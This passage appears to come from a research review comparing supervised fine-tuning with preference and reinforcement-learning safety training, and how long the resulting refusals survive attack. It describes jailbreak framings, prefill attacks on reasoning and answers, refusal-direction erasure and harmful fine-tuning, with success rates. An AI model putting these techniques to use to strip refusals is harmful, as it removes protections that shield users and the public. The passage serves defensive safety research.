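Two studies removed the reward and kept the on-policy samples. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to a jailbreak as they would to the plain request inside it. The model in training sees the jailbreak and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model sees the plain request and assigns a probability to each token of that answer. Training reduces the average of:

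d = log π(token | jailbreak, earlier tokens) − log π_frozen(token | plain request, earlier tokens)

Suppose the jailbreak presents the scam-email request as part of a film script. The model assigns "Subject:" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, while the frozen copy assigns it 0.01. Then d is ln 90, or about 4.5, and training lowers the token's probability. If the model assigns 0.1 to a first token that begins a refusal and the frozen copy assigns it 0.99, d is about −2.3, and training raises that token's probability.

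For comparison, Han and colleagues ran SFT on the original model's refusals of the plain requests, as Irpan and colleagues had done. Both methods worked against existing jailbreaks, reducing the ASR from 32–38% to 0–1% with on-policy training and 0–4% with SFT.

A difference between SFT and on-policy training emerged when the team used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded on about 97% of held-out requests against the undefended models. On Qwen3-4B, the ASR was about 12% after SFT and 0% after on-policy training, and on Qwen3-8B it was 4% and 1%. According to the abstract, SFT stopped 87% of attacks on average, but the detailed results imply about 95%, and only the Qwen3-4B result is close to 87%.

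The two methods made gpt-oss-20b about equally resistant to attacks, but SFT also cut its accuracy on three general benchmarks to below 10% and made it refuse many more harmless requests. A model damaged this badly may resist attacks only because it can't do much. On-policy training preserved considerably more of the model's ability.

On-policy training helped Qwen3-4B even without a preference reward, and even though that model doesn't reason before answering. But the method also gives feedback on every token the model writes, while SFT only trains it on finished refusals, so the improvement may not come entirely from training on the model's own samples.

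*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes a similar comparison on five reasoning models. Here the frozen copy received the harmful request with an added instruction to refuse it. The model in training wrote its own answers and learned to match the copy's probabilities on them. The SFT baseline was trained on answers that the original model wrote when instructed to refuse, with unsafe answers filtered out. Both methods used prompts from SafeChain and updated all the weights.

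The table shows the average ASR under PAIR and under a prefilling attack that inserts a compliant sentence at the start of the reasoning.

| Model | Prefilling, original | Prefilling, SFT | Prefilling, on-policy | PAIR, SFT | PAIR, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
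| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2% | 14.3% | 3.6% | 34.8% | 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 18.0% | 20.5% |

On-policy training did better than SFT under prefilling on every model, although SFT had already removed most of the vulnerability. Under PAIR, SFT did better on three of the five models. Against handwritten jailbreaks, on-policy training did better on all the Qwen3 models but worse on both R1 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, on-policy training achieved a perfect prefilling score, but the model refused 20.8% of one set of harmless requests, compared with 7.6% for SFT.

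The instruction given to the frozen copy mattered much more than the training method. After on-policy training of Qwen3-0.6B with the weakest of three instructions, an average of 73.0% of answers to the HarmBench test requests were harmful, compared with 5.1% with the strictest instruction. In the main comparison, the averages were 7.6% for SFT and 4.4% for on-policy training.

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the SFT baseline, provides evidence against the need for online training. SFT on Qwen3-0.6B's own filtered answers made the model safer than GRPO did, with comparable reasoning ability, and took about a seventh of the time. The comparison covers only one small model, but it shows that adding a reward and on-policy samples doesn't guarantee safer behaviour.

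Lee and colleagues also compared SFT on the model's own answers with SFT on a larger model's answers to prompts from the same dataset. Training on the model's own answers led to fewer harmful answers on HarmBench, with 40.4% rather than 58.6% for Qwen3-0.6B and 28.7% rather than 47.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. Some of the benefit that people attribute to online training may therefore come from training on text the model wrote itself, which SFT can also do.

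### Prefilling the reasoning as well as the answer

An attacker who can prefill a reasoning model's output may write part of its reasoning, the opening of its answer, or both. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of prefilled reasoning by making models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning, taken from a small, unsafe DeepSeek model. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B.

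Reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter model had the opposite effect on the small model, raising its share of safe answers from 14.0% to 51.1%. The same reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's share to 84.4%, so even fairly safe reasoning can make a model's answers less safe if the model would have reasoned more safely by itself.

*Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) used 100 harmful requests to test the reasoning and the answer separately on three hosted models. The harmful reasoning came from a model without safety training.

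| Text supplied by the attacker | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Generic answer opening | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Answer opening about the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasoning and generic opening | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Reasoning and opening about the request | 97% | 76% | 0% |

Supplying harmful reasoning had no effect by itself, but it made an answer prefill much more effective on Gemini and DeepSeek. Brůna and colleagues think this is because the reasoning ended with a complete sentence, so the model could still begin its answer with a refusal. An unfinished answer opening leaves much less room to refuse. The complete ending may explain why these results differ from those of Peng and colleagues, whose borrowed reasoning stopped partway, so the model had to continue it.

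*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest survey. It tested 23 types of prefill, with five versions of each, on 50 open-model configurations. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of the 115 attempts worked, so the figures apply to an attacker who keeps trying.

Prefilling the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b overcame its refusals on 25% of the requests. Leaving the reasoning empty and prefilling the answer overcame them on at least 99%. Despite the model's extensive reinforcement learning, its refusals largely disappeared when it couldn't reason first. Skipping the reasoning also made the model worse at mathematics. A reasoning prefill written to resemble the model's usual thinking had an attack success rate of 92.2% and reduced its mathematical ability only slightly.

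Two versions of Qwen3-Next show the same pattern. The best general-purpose prefill had an ASR of over 90% on the version without reasoning and about 32% on the version with it. A prefill tailored to the reasoning version raised its ASR to 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short raised it to 83.8%. The versions also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of visible reasoning.

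How robust a reasoning model looks can also depend heavily on whether its reasoning is scored. DeepSeek-R1 and several other models often wrote detailed harmful text in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted this as a successful attack, while the self-distillation study judged only the final answer.

### Training on flawed reasoning

Online reinforcement learning soon runs short of harmful openings to learn from, so Peng and colleagues supplied flawed openings. Their method, RECAP, starts the model's response with unsafe reasoning on some harmful prompts and overcautious reasoning on some harmless ones. The model writes the rest, and the reward depends on its final answer. Training updates the model only on the tokens it wrote, so it learns to recover from flawed reasoning without learning to produce it.

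The RECAP experiments used two DeepSeek models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 prompts covering safety, over-refusal and mathematics. The comparison models were trained with SFT or with DAPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm RECAP also uses, but without the flawed beginnings. Compared with ordinary DAPO, RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, and made the models more helpful on harmless requests. When the test included harmful reasoning prefills, RECAP's safety score was 24% above those of the other methods.

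The comparison with ordinary DAPO holds the reward, on-policy continuations and visible reasoning constant, and varies the context from which the model continues. Ordinary reinforcement learning left a large weakness. Training from suitable contexts reduced it, much as recovery examples had done for SFT in Qi and colleagues' work. The benefit extended to jailbreaks without a prefill, and it persisted when Peng and colleagues repeatedly replaced the model's reasoning with harmful text.

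SFT can also use flawed beginnings. *STAR-S* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reason correctly after a flawed start, again without training it on the flawed part. The draft-checking SFT model in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* lost only 3.68% of its safety on average when the experimenters added prefilling to other jailbreaks. Recovery and visible reasoning are therefore not specific to reinforcement learning.

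### What developers report

Peng and colleagues at Meta ran the most useful developer study for this comparison, because it includes SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method teaches models to reason about written safety policies, partly through reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the procedure.

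Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every prefilling attempt in tests by Brůna and colleagues, who report that Anthropic's published safety evaluations include susceptibility to prefilling. The model learned harmlessness through Constitutional AI, which combines SFT with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. We can't attribute its robustness to either part without versions trained on each alone. Brůna and colleagues suggest that the model may have some ability to detect that it didn't write the prefilled text. This would protect it in a different way from a deeper refusal, and might not help against an ordinary jailbreak.

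### Harmful fine-tuning remains untested

None of these comparisons of safety-training methods includes harmful fine-tuning in its main results. Kim et al. and Han et al. tested jailbreak prompts, while the self-distillation study and Peng et al. tested both jailbreak prompts and prefilling. Jia et al. and Lee et al. used sets of harmful requests, without attacks adapted to the trained models. The apparent advantages of online training are therefore against attacks that don't change the model's weights.

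Other researchers have studied reinforcement learning as a way to remove refusals. *Bait* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, reports that harmful reinforcement learning on AI agents damages safety more than harmful SFT does, and cites four concurrent studies with the same finding. Wallace and colleagues found, when they attacked gpt-oss-120b, that harmful reinforcement learning also preserves more of the model's ability. A test of whether refusals taught by reinforcement learning last longer would need to include both kinds of attack, since refusals that survive harmful SFT might not survive harmful reinforcement learning.

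## What each training method changes inside the model

Attack tests measure whether refusals hold, but not why. Two models with the same attack success rate could refuse through different internal mechanisms, and one model's refusals might be much easier to remove than the other's. Several groups have studied the internals of trained models, and one has compared SFT with preference training on the same base models.

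### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, and every layer adds something to the list. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless requests by subtracting one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

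Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number is related to refusal. If the scam-email request has the activation (5, 3), erasing the refusal direction changes it to (0, 3), leaving the second number intact. In a real model the direction usually involves all the numbers, but erasing it works the same way.

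Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing a single direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. They found such a direction both in models they labelled as aligned by preference optimisation and in models they labelled as aligned by fine-tuning alone. Preference training, at least as the models' developers used it, had not replaced this simple mechanism with one that was harder to find.

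*Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises evidence that many directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of requests too vague to answer. Each kind had its own direction, but steering the model along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. So if two training methods produce different refusal directions, their models won't necessarily behave differently.

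### Activation patching

The refusal direction describes how a model represents refusal, but not which parts of the model produce it. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. In activation patching, researchers run a model on a harmful request and a harmless one. They then repeat the harmful run with one part's output replaced by its output from the harmless run, and calculate:

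effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

Here L is the logit of the most likely refusing token minus the logit of the most likely complying token. Suppose L is 6 for the scam-email request and −4 for a request to write a birthday invitation. If replacing the output of one MLP lowers L for the scam-email request from 6 to 3, the effect is (3 − 6)/(−4 − 6), or 0.3, so that MLP accounts for 30% of the difference. A negative effect means that the replacement strengthened the refusal, so the part's original output had been weakening the refusal.

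This calculation is about the choice between refusing and complying at the start of an answer. It does not show whether the model could recover from a harmful opening, and neither does a high KL divergence on the first few tokens.

### Three methods on the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used both techniques to compare training methods in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026). They trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with SFT, with ORPO, and with a variant of SFT in which each answer begins with reasoning about whether the request is harmful. They left out online reinforcement learning because the model would generate its own training answers, so the data would no longer be matched.

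The training data weren't fully matched, because ORPO used a separate set of prompts built from BeaverTails. ORPO probably trained on almost three times as much safety data as either kind of SFT, and on few or no ordinary instructions.

In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72. These values are high, since unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near 0. Sampling alone probably doesn't explain the remaining difference between the methods. When Nguyen and colleagues recalculated each direction in Gemma from different samples of prompts, the similarity between versions of the same direction stayed above 0.9.

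The strength of the direction across layers followed a similar pattern. After SFT and ORPO, it peaked at layers 22–27 in Llama and 22–30 in Qwen. After SFT with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network in both models. In Gemma, however, the ORPO direction was strongest in the late layers.

The clearest internal difference was therefore between training with and without reasoning, not between SFT and preference training. This fits the shortcut hypothesis. The format of the answers could explain part of the difference, because a model about to write out its reasoning is preparing different text from one about to refuse. But the Llama version often refused direct harmful requests without visible reasoning, and its direction still differed from the other two, so format probably doesn't explain all of it.

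Patching gave less consistent results. The table shows which parts of the model influenced refusal most. A positive effect means that the part supported refusal.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head working against refusal (−0.33) | One MLP supporting refusal (+0.90) | Several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | MLPs with opposing effects (−0.44 and +0.25) | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs |
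| Qwen3-8B | MLPs supporting refusal | An MLP working against refusal (−0.36) | MLPs supporting refusal (up to +0.48) |

In Llama, the attention head that worked against refusal had a weaker effect after the other two kinds of training, at −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods. The most influential part was always an MLP, and it stayed among the top five in all 1,000 resamplings of the prompts. The strongest attention head in Qwen's ORPO version had an effect of only 0.19.

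Switching from SFT to ORPO thus moved influence from a head to MLPs in Llama, but left the overall pattern much the same in Gemma and Qwen. Even the change in Llama is hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues used the same random seed for all their training runs, so their results don't show how much two SFT runs on the same data would differ. Results also varied somewhat when they ran the same model twice. Gemma's ORPO version refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run but complied with them in a second, supposedly identical run.

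### Results by type of attack

The same models went through three behavioural tests: 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, and 250 harmless requests from XSTest.

| Model and test | Base model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WildJailbreak ASR | 55.5% | 47.8% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama, StrongREJECT ASR | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
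| Llama, XSTest refusals | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, WildJailbreak ASR | 59.1% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 3.4% |
| Gemma, StrongREJECT ASR | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma, XSTest refusals | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak ASR | 51.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, StrongREJECT ASR | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Qwen, XSTest refusals | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

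ORPO had the lowest attack success rate on every model in both attack tests, although according to a summary in the paper's appendix, SFT with reasoning reduced it the most. ORPO also refused fewer harmless requests than SFT on all three models, so indiscriminate refusal doesn't explain its lower attack success rate.

The StrongREJECT prompts consist of 60 direct requests and 60 prompts for each of six jailbreaks. Four of the jailbreaks reframe the request, for example with role play or an encyclopedia format. The other two disguise its text by removing vowels or substituting letters.

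On Llama, SFT was weakest against framing attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) was 65% for role play and 56.7% for a prompt that asks the model to sound happy to help, compared with about 20% to 30% for the other jailbreaks. Reasoning lowered the ASR for those two framings to between 10% and 17%, and ORPO blocked nearly every attack. Results on Gemma were similar. The ASR for framing attacks was about 50% to 60% after SFT and still about 20% for two of them with reasoning, while ORPO blocked every prompt.

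Qwen didn't follow this pattern. All its trained versions resisted framing fairly well, and the differences between their overall StrongREJECT rates are within sampling error. The remaining weakness was disguised text, which had worked on the base model more than 70% of the time. The ORPO version still answered 11 of the 60 requests that had vowels removed, and these made up most of the 16 successful attacks against it in the whole test. Nguyen and colleagues treat these breakdowns as preliminary because there were only 60 prompts per type.

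They attribute SFT's weakness against framing to attention heads, which they describe as sensitive to particular words. This could be true of Llama, but it doesn't fit their results for Gemma. Patching showed that influence in Gemma was spread evenly after both SFT and ORPO, yet framing attacks succeeded about half the time against one and never against the other. In Qwen, by contrast, ordinary SFT and SFT with reasoning led to nearly the same attack success rate on WildJailbreak, even though the most influential MLPs supported refusal after ordinary SFT and the top one worked against it after SFT with reasoning.

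The difference in training data is at least as good an explanation for ORPO's lead. Some of the lead may also come from a loss of ability, since a weaker model is less able to help with harmful requests. Llama's ORPO version answered 28.5% of a sample of multiple-choice MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The SFT version wasn't much better, at 35.5%. On Gemma, the scores were 45.0% for ORPO and about 53% for SFT.

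Nguyen and colleagues also steered activations away from refusal to reduce over-refusal, which is the closest they came to testing how easily refusals can be removed. On Gemma's ORPO version, refusals of harmless requests fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. On Qwen's SFT version, refusals of harmless requests fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, and the ASR rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. The two cases differ in both the model and the training method, so the smaller rise in ASR can't be attributed to ORPO alone. The study didn't include a matching test on Gemma's SFT version, and it didn't test prefilling or harmful fine-tuning.

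### Earlier studies of DPO

Two studies from 2024 examined how DPO changes a model's MLPs. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues built an artificial language in which each instruction combines an action with an object. The combination determines whether an instruction is unsafe, just as designing a bomb is unsafe but designing a bicycle is not. The researchers trained models of about 3 million parameters to respond to unsafe instructions with a meaningless token and to follow the safe ones.

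One study compared SFT, DPO and unlearning. Its unlearning method trained the model to imitate the good answer and lowered the probability of the bad one. All three methods slightly changed the MLP weights in a way that strongly affected unsafe inputs and barely affected safe ones, so the activations for the two kinds of input formed separate clusters. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the weight changes had little effect on them.

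DPO's larger change made the model more resistant to one attack. When an input mixed a safe task with an unsafe one, the SFT model produced 88.1% of the forbidden output, compared with 31.5% for DPO and 27.1% for unlearning. With a learning rate ten times lower, the figures were 92.5%, 56.1% and 51.2%. None of the methods helped much against two stronger jailbreaks. At the higher learning rate, the models produced 96% to 100% of the forbidden output under those attacks.

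Jain and colleagues then moved the SFT model's weights further in the direction safety training had moved them. This made the model substantially more robust to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe inputs. In this setting, SFT and DPO therefore seem to differ more in the size of the change they make than in the kind of change, and a developer might get some of DPO's benefit by taking SFT's changes further.

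The experiment provides little evidence about the data hypothesis because every refusal consisted of the same token, an extreme case of a stock refusal. More varied answers might have led to different internal changes. The team also found separate clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, but those models had been through several kinds of training, so the result doesn't help compare the methods.

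The other study, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), tested an explanation that Andrew Lee and colleagues had proposed earlier that year, that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of a few "toxic neurons" that promote offensive words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 Medium with DPO to write less toxic text. They then set only the 256 most toxic neurons in the original models to their average activity after DPO.

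Changing only the toxic neurons reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. On Llama, DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488. Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of them moved away from toxicity and the rest moved towards it, leaving a modest net reduction. Changing only the neurons that moved away from toxicity lowered Llama's score to 0.278.

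Yang, Sondej and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful abilities "merely thinly masked", and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. They didn't test this by fine-tuning the models further. They also had no SFT model for comparison, although they expect that SFT and RLHF would produce similarly scattered changes. Their task, avoiding offensive words when continuing a text, differs from refusing a request, so the results may not apply to refusals.

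### What remains after refusals have gone

If a model can represent harm without refusing, an attack could remove its refusals and leave its recognition of harm in place. *Any-Depth Alignment* tests this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Partway through an answer, the experimenters inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They trained the probe to distinguish harmful from harmless conversations using the activations at that marker. Its accuracy was above 99.5% across several model families.

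They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-IT on harmless Alpaca data and checked whether the probe still worked with 100 harmful tokens prefilled. After 1,000 updates, the probe still flagged more than 99% of the harmful answers. When they fine-tuned on harmful data instead, it flagged about 90% on Gemma and nearly 100% on Llama 2.

Refusals were much less durable. A version of Gemma trained on recovery examples with Qi and colleagues' method initially refused about 90% of the time after the same prefill, but after just 50 updates on Alpaca it refused about 10% of the time.

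The surviving signal may have little to do with safety training. A model trained on a large part of the internet has probably learned to distinguish a scam email from a birthday invitation before it is trained to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest something similar, because the earliest layers affected refusal in nearly all their models. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose its next word.

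This could help explain why safety is often easy to restore. Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only 10 to 50 safety examples to bring refusals back after harmless fine-tuning, which would make sense if the examples only had to reconnect the model's existing recognition of harm to refusal. The evidence doesn't favour SFT or preference training, since the tests used released models and didn't isolate the effect of either. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) also found that recognition of harm survives some ways of removing refusals better than others.

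### Whether internal differences predict durability

Researchers disagree about which internal patterns are fragile. Yang, Sondej and colleagues see scattered changes as a weakness, because a disturbance anywhere could upset the balance. Nguyen and colleagues see concentration as the weakness and list evenly distributed refusal among the properties a safe model should have. Both views are plausible, but neither team fine-tuned its models further to see which kind of refusal lasted longer.

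Another property on Nguyen and colleagues' list is that developers should be able to correct safety behaviour with small, targeted edits, for example when a model refuses too many harmless requests. With an open model, an attacker could make the same kind of edit. A training method that makes these edits easier might therefore also make refusals easier to remove.

Internal measurements also predicted poorly in the closest case researchers have tested. Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in weights and activations predicted the loss of old abilities much less well than the KL divergence between the models' outputs did. Zhang and colleagues' gradient norms for stock refusals don't measure durability either.

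The evidence that SFT and ORPO produce similar refusal directions is only a weak reason to expect their refusals to be similarly durable. ORPO's different use of attention heads in Llama is an equally weak reason to expect its refusals to be more durable. Internal measurements can be misleading. By the probe's measure, Gemma's safety had barely changed after 1,000 updates on harmless data, yet 50 such updates removed most of the refusals that recovery training had added.

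## What the durability test can and cannot distinguish

Internal measurements haven't predicted which refusals last longest, so a comparison of SFT with preference training has to rely on attacks. An attack helps to decide between hypotheses only if they predict different results, and most published attacks are so strong that the hypotheses predict the same result.

### A likelihood-ratio example

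According to the depth hypothesis, preference training makes refusals more durable than SFT does. According to the shortcut hypothesis, it doesn't. When a researcher attacks a preference-trained model, Bayes' rule gives the effect of the result on the odds:

new odds on depth = old odds × [P(result | depth) / P(result | shortcut)]

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a strong attack breaks 90% of such models under both hypotheses. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1 if the attack succeeds and 0.1/0.1 = 1 if it fails, so neither result changes the odds, even if the attack is repeated on a hundred models.

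A weaker attack might break 30% of preference-trained models if the depth hypothesis is right and 60% if the shortcut hypothesis is right. Each success then halves the odds of the depth hypothesis against the shortcut hypothesis (0.3/0.6), and each failure multiplies them by 1.75 (0.7/0.4). If the attack breaks three models out of ten, the odds rise by a factor of 0.5³ × 1.75⁷, or about 6.3. If it breaks six, they fall by a factor of about 6.8. This calculation assumes the ten results are independent, which would be wrong for ten models from the same developer.

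Most of the 2023 attacks show little about how the two training methods compare, since they broke nearly every model regardless of its training. Attacks have become stronger since. Microsoft (2026) reports that training gpt-oss-20b on a single prompt about fake news made it more vulnerable in every category of SORRY-Bench. Such results are strong evidence against the extreme claim that preference training makes refusals practically impossible to remove, since the attacks should have failed if that were true. They don't show whether preference training increases the effort an attack takes.

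### Floors, ceilings and the price of an attack

An attack hides differences between models if it takes them all close to the maximum ASR (a ceiling effect) or barely affects any of them (a floor effect). *TamperBench* is a good example of a ceiling effect. It ran nine attacks on 21 open models, searched 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. It measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is. Every model exceeded 0.74 under its worst attack, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without special defences all ended between 0.86 and 0.90.

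The team also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A tuned version of the defence Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the same comparison scored at least 0.82. The 0.07 is a favourable estimate because the team had tuned Booster against the weaker attack, but testing only with the strong attack would have hidden any benefit.

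A better measure is the number of harmful examples or training steps an attacker needs to reach a fixed ASR, such as 50%. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, note that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. In the six-step attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate of harmful answers crossed 50% after about three updates. A model that crossed 50% after twelve would take four times as many updates to break, though both models might reach 88% by the fiftieth update.

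The crossing can also be located more precisely at 50%, because the curve is usually steep there. Llama's ASR was rising by about 27 points per update, so an error of 4 points would move the estimated crossing by only 0.15 of an update. With a threshold near the ceiling, the same error could move the estimate by hundreds of updates.

The TL-15 certificate, which Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) mention in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about refusals should likewise specify the kind of attack as well as how long the model withstands it, because a model can resist one kind and not another. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes tests of defences built to survive harmful fine-tuning. Prefilling and abliteration, which erases the refusal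 direction, raised the attack success rate from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

Step counts in the literature are hard to compare. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists how many fine-tuning steps earlier studies tested, but these are the lengths of full runs, not the number of steps an attacker needed. The studies also differed in batch size, data and learning rate. According to a review by Casper and colleagues that the TamperBench team cites, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers have found the best defences last several hundred.

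The result also depends on how often the models are checked. Dahlgren and Muhamed checked theirs every 100 steps, which may be often enough to track the relearning of dangerous knowledge but would miss the whole collapse of Llama 2's refusals. They found that safety sometimes recovers temporarily during an attack, so a curve can cross 50% more than once. Their summary measure multiplies safety by general ability at each check and adds up the results over the attack. This lowers the score of a model that is safe only because it has stopped working, but it also raises the score of a model that starts out safer, so it doesn't measure durability alone.

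### What a fair comparison has to match

| Match | What could mislead otherwise |
|---|---|
| Base model | Differences in pretraining look like effects of safety training |
| Training prompts | One model has seen more harmful requests, or requests closer to the attacker's data |
| Wording of refusals | Stock phrases may be easier to overwrite than natural answers |
| Amount of training | One model has moved further from its starting point |
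| Starting ASR | An unsafe model has little safety left to lose, which helps explain Gong and colleagues' conflicting rankings |
| Over-refusal | A model that refuses nearly everything looks durable |
| Earlier SFT | Refusals that seem to come from preference training may come from the SFT stage before it |

If a model learns to refuse faster with DPO than with SFT, the two methods can't be matched on both the amount of training and the starting attack success rate (ASR). A researcher could save copies of each model throughout safety training and compare the methods under attack twice, once using copies matched on updates and once using copies matched on starting ASR. If the methods rank differently in the two comparisons, neither comparison is trustworthy alone.

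Wording is hardest to match for online reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training answers. One solution is to run reinforcement learning first, then use the finished model's refusals as the SFT examples. Shenfeld and colleagues did this in their work on forgetting. To control for the earlier SFT stage, both arms can start from the same SFT model, with one continuing SFT and the other getting preference training on the same prompts, so that neither has an extra stage.

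General ability should also be checked, and refusal rates reported separately, because a harmfulness score depends on both a model's willingness to answer and its skill. TamperBench compared base models with their post-trained versions, which tests whole training pipelines rather than SFT against preference training. After attacks, post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than their base versions. At 4 billion parameters, the average harmfulness scores were 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model. For Llama 3, the post-trained versions were more harmful, particularly at 1 billion parameters. But attacked Llama models refused about equally often with and without post-training, and the post-trained ones seem to have scored higher because they wrote better answers.

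### How many prompts and how many training runs

Suppose two models answer 50% and 60% of the 330 HEx-PHI requests harmfully after an attack. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 330 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 330) = 0.0385

The 10-point gap is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points. If the true gap were 10 points, an experiment of this size would detect it about three times in four. Detecting a 5-point gap as reliably would require four times as many prompts. With 50 test questions, as in Gong and colleagues' study, a 10-point gap would be one standard error.

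The durability test accounts only for variation from the choice of prompts. It can show whether two particular models differ, but not whether two training methods do, because a second run of the same method could produce a rather different model.

Qi, Wei and colleagues measured how much attack results vary by retesting two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. Its original test had no randomness, since the harmful examples always came in the same order. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat without the defence.

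Qi and colleagues tested whether TAR keeps a model from recovering knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In the original study, two attacks left accuracy on a multiple-choice test at about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy.

Small technical choices had similar effects. Attacks succeeded more consistently when they used a standard training library instead of the defence's own code, or when they raised the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and then lowered it gradually. TAR had been causing enormous gradients in the first few steps, which probably disrupted the attacker's training, and raising the learning rate more slowly avoided them. Scores also depended on the test format. An early version of TAR scored about 25%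 on plainly formatted questions and over 45% on the same questions in the model's chat format.

An attacker can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result, so security depends on the worst of five runs. A comparison of training methods also needs the average, taken over repeated runs of both the safety training and the attack. Qi and colleagues varied only the attack. Researchers still know little about how much durability varies between runs of the same safety training.

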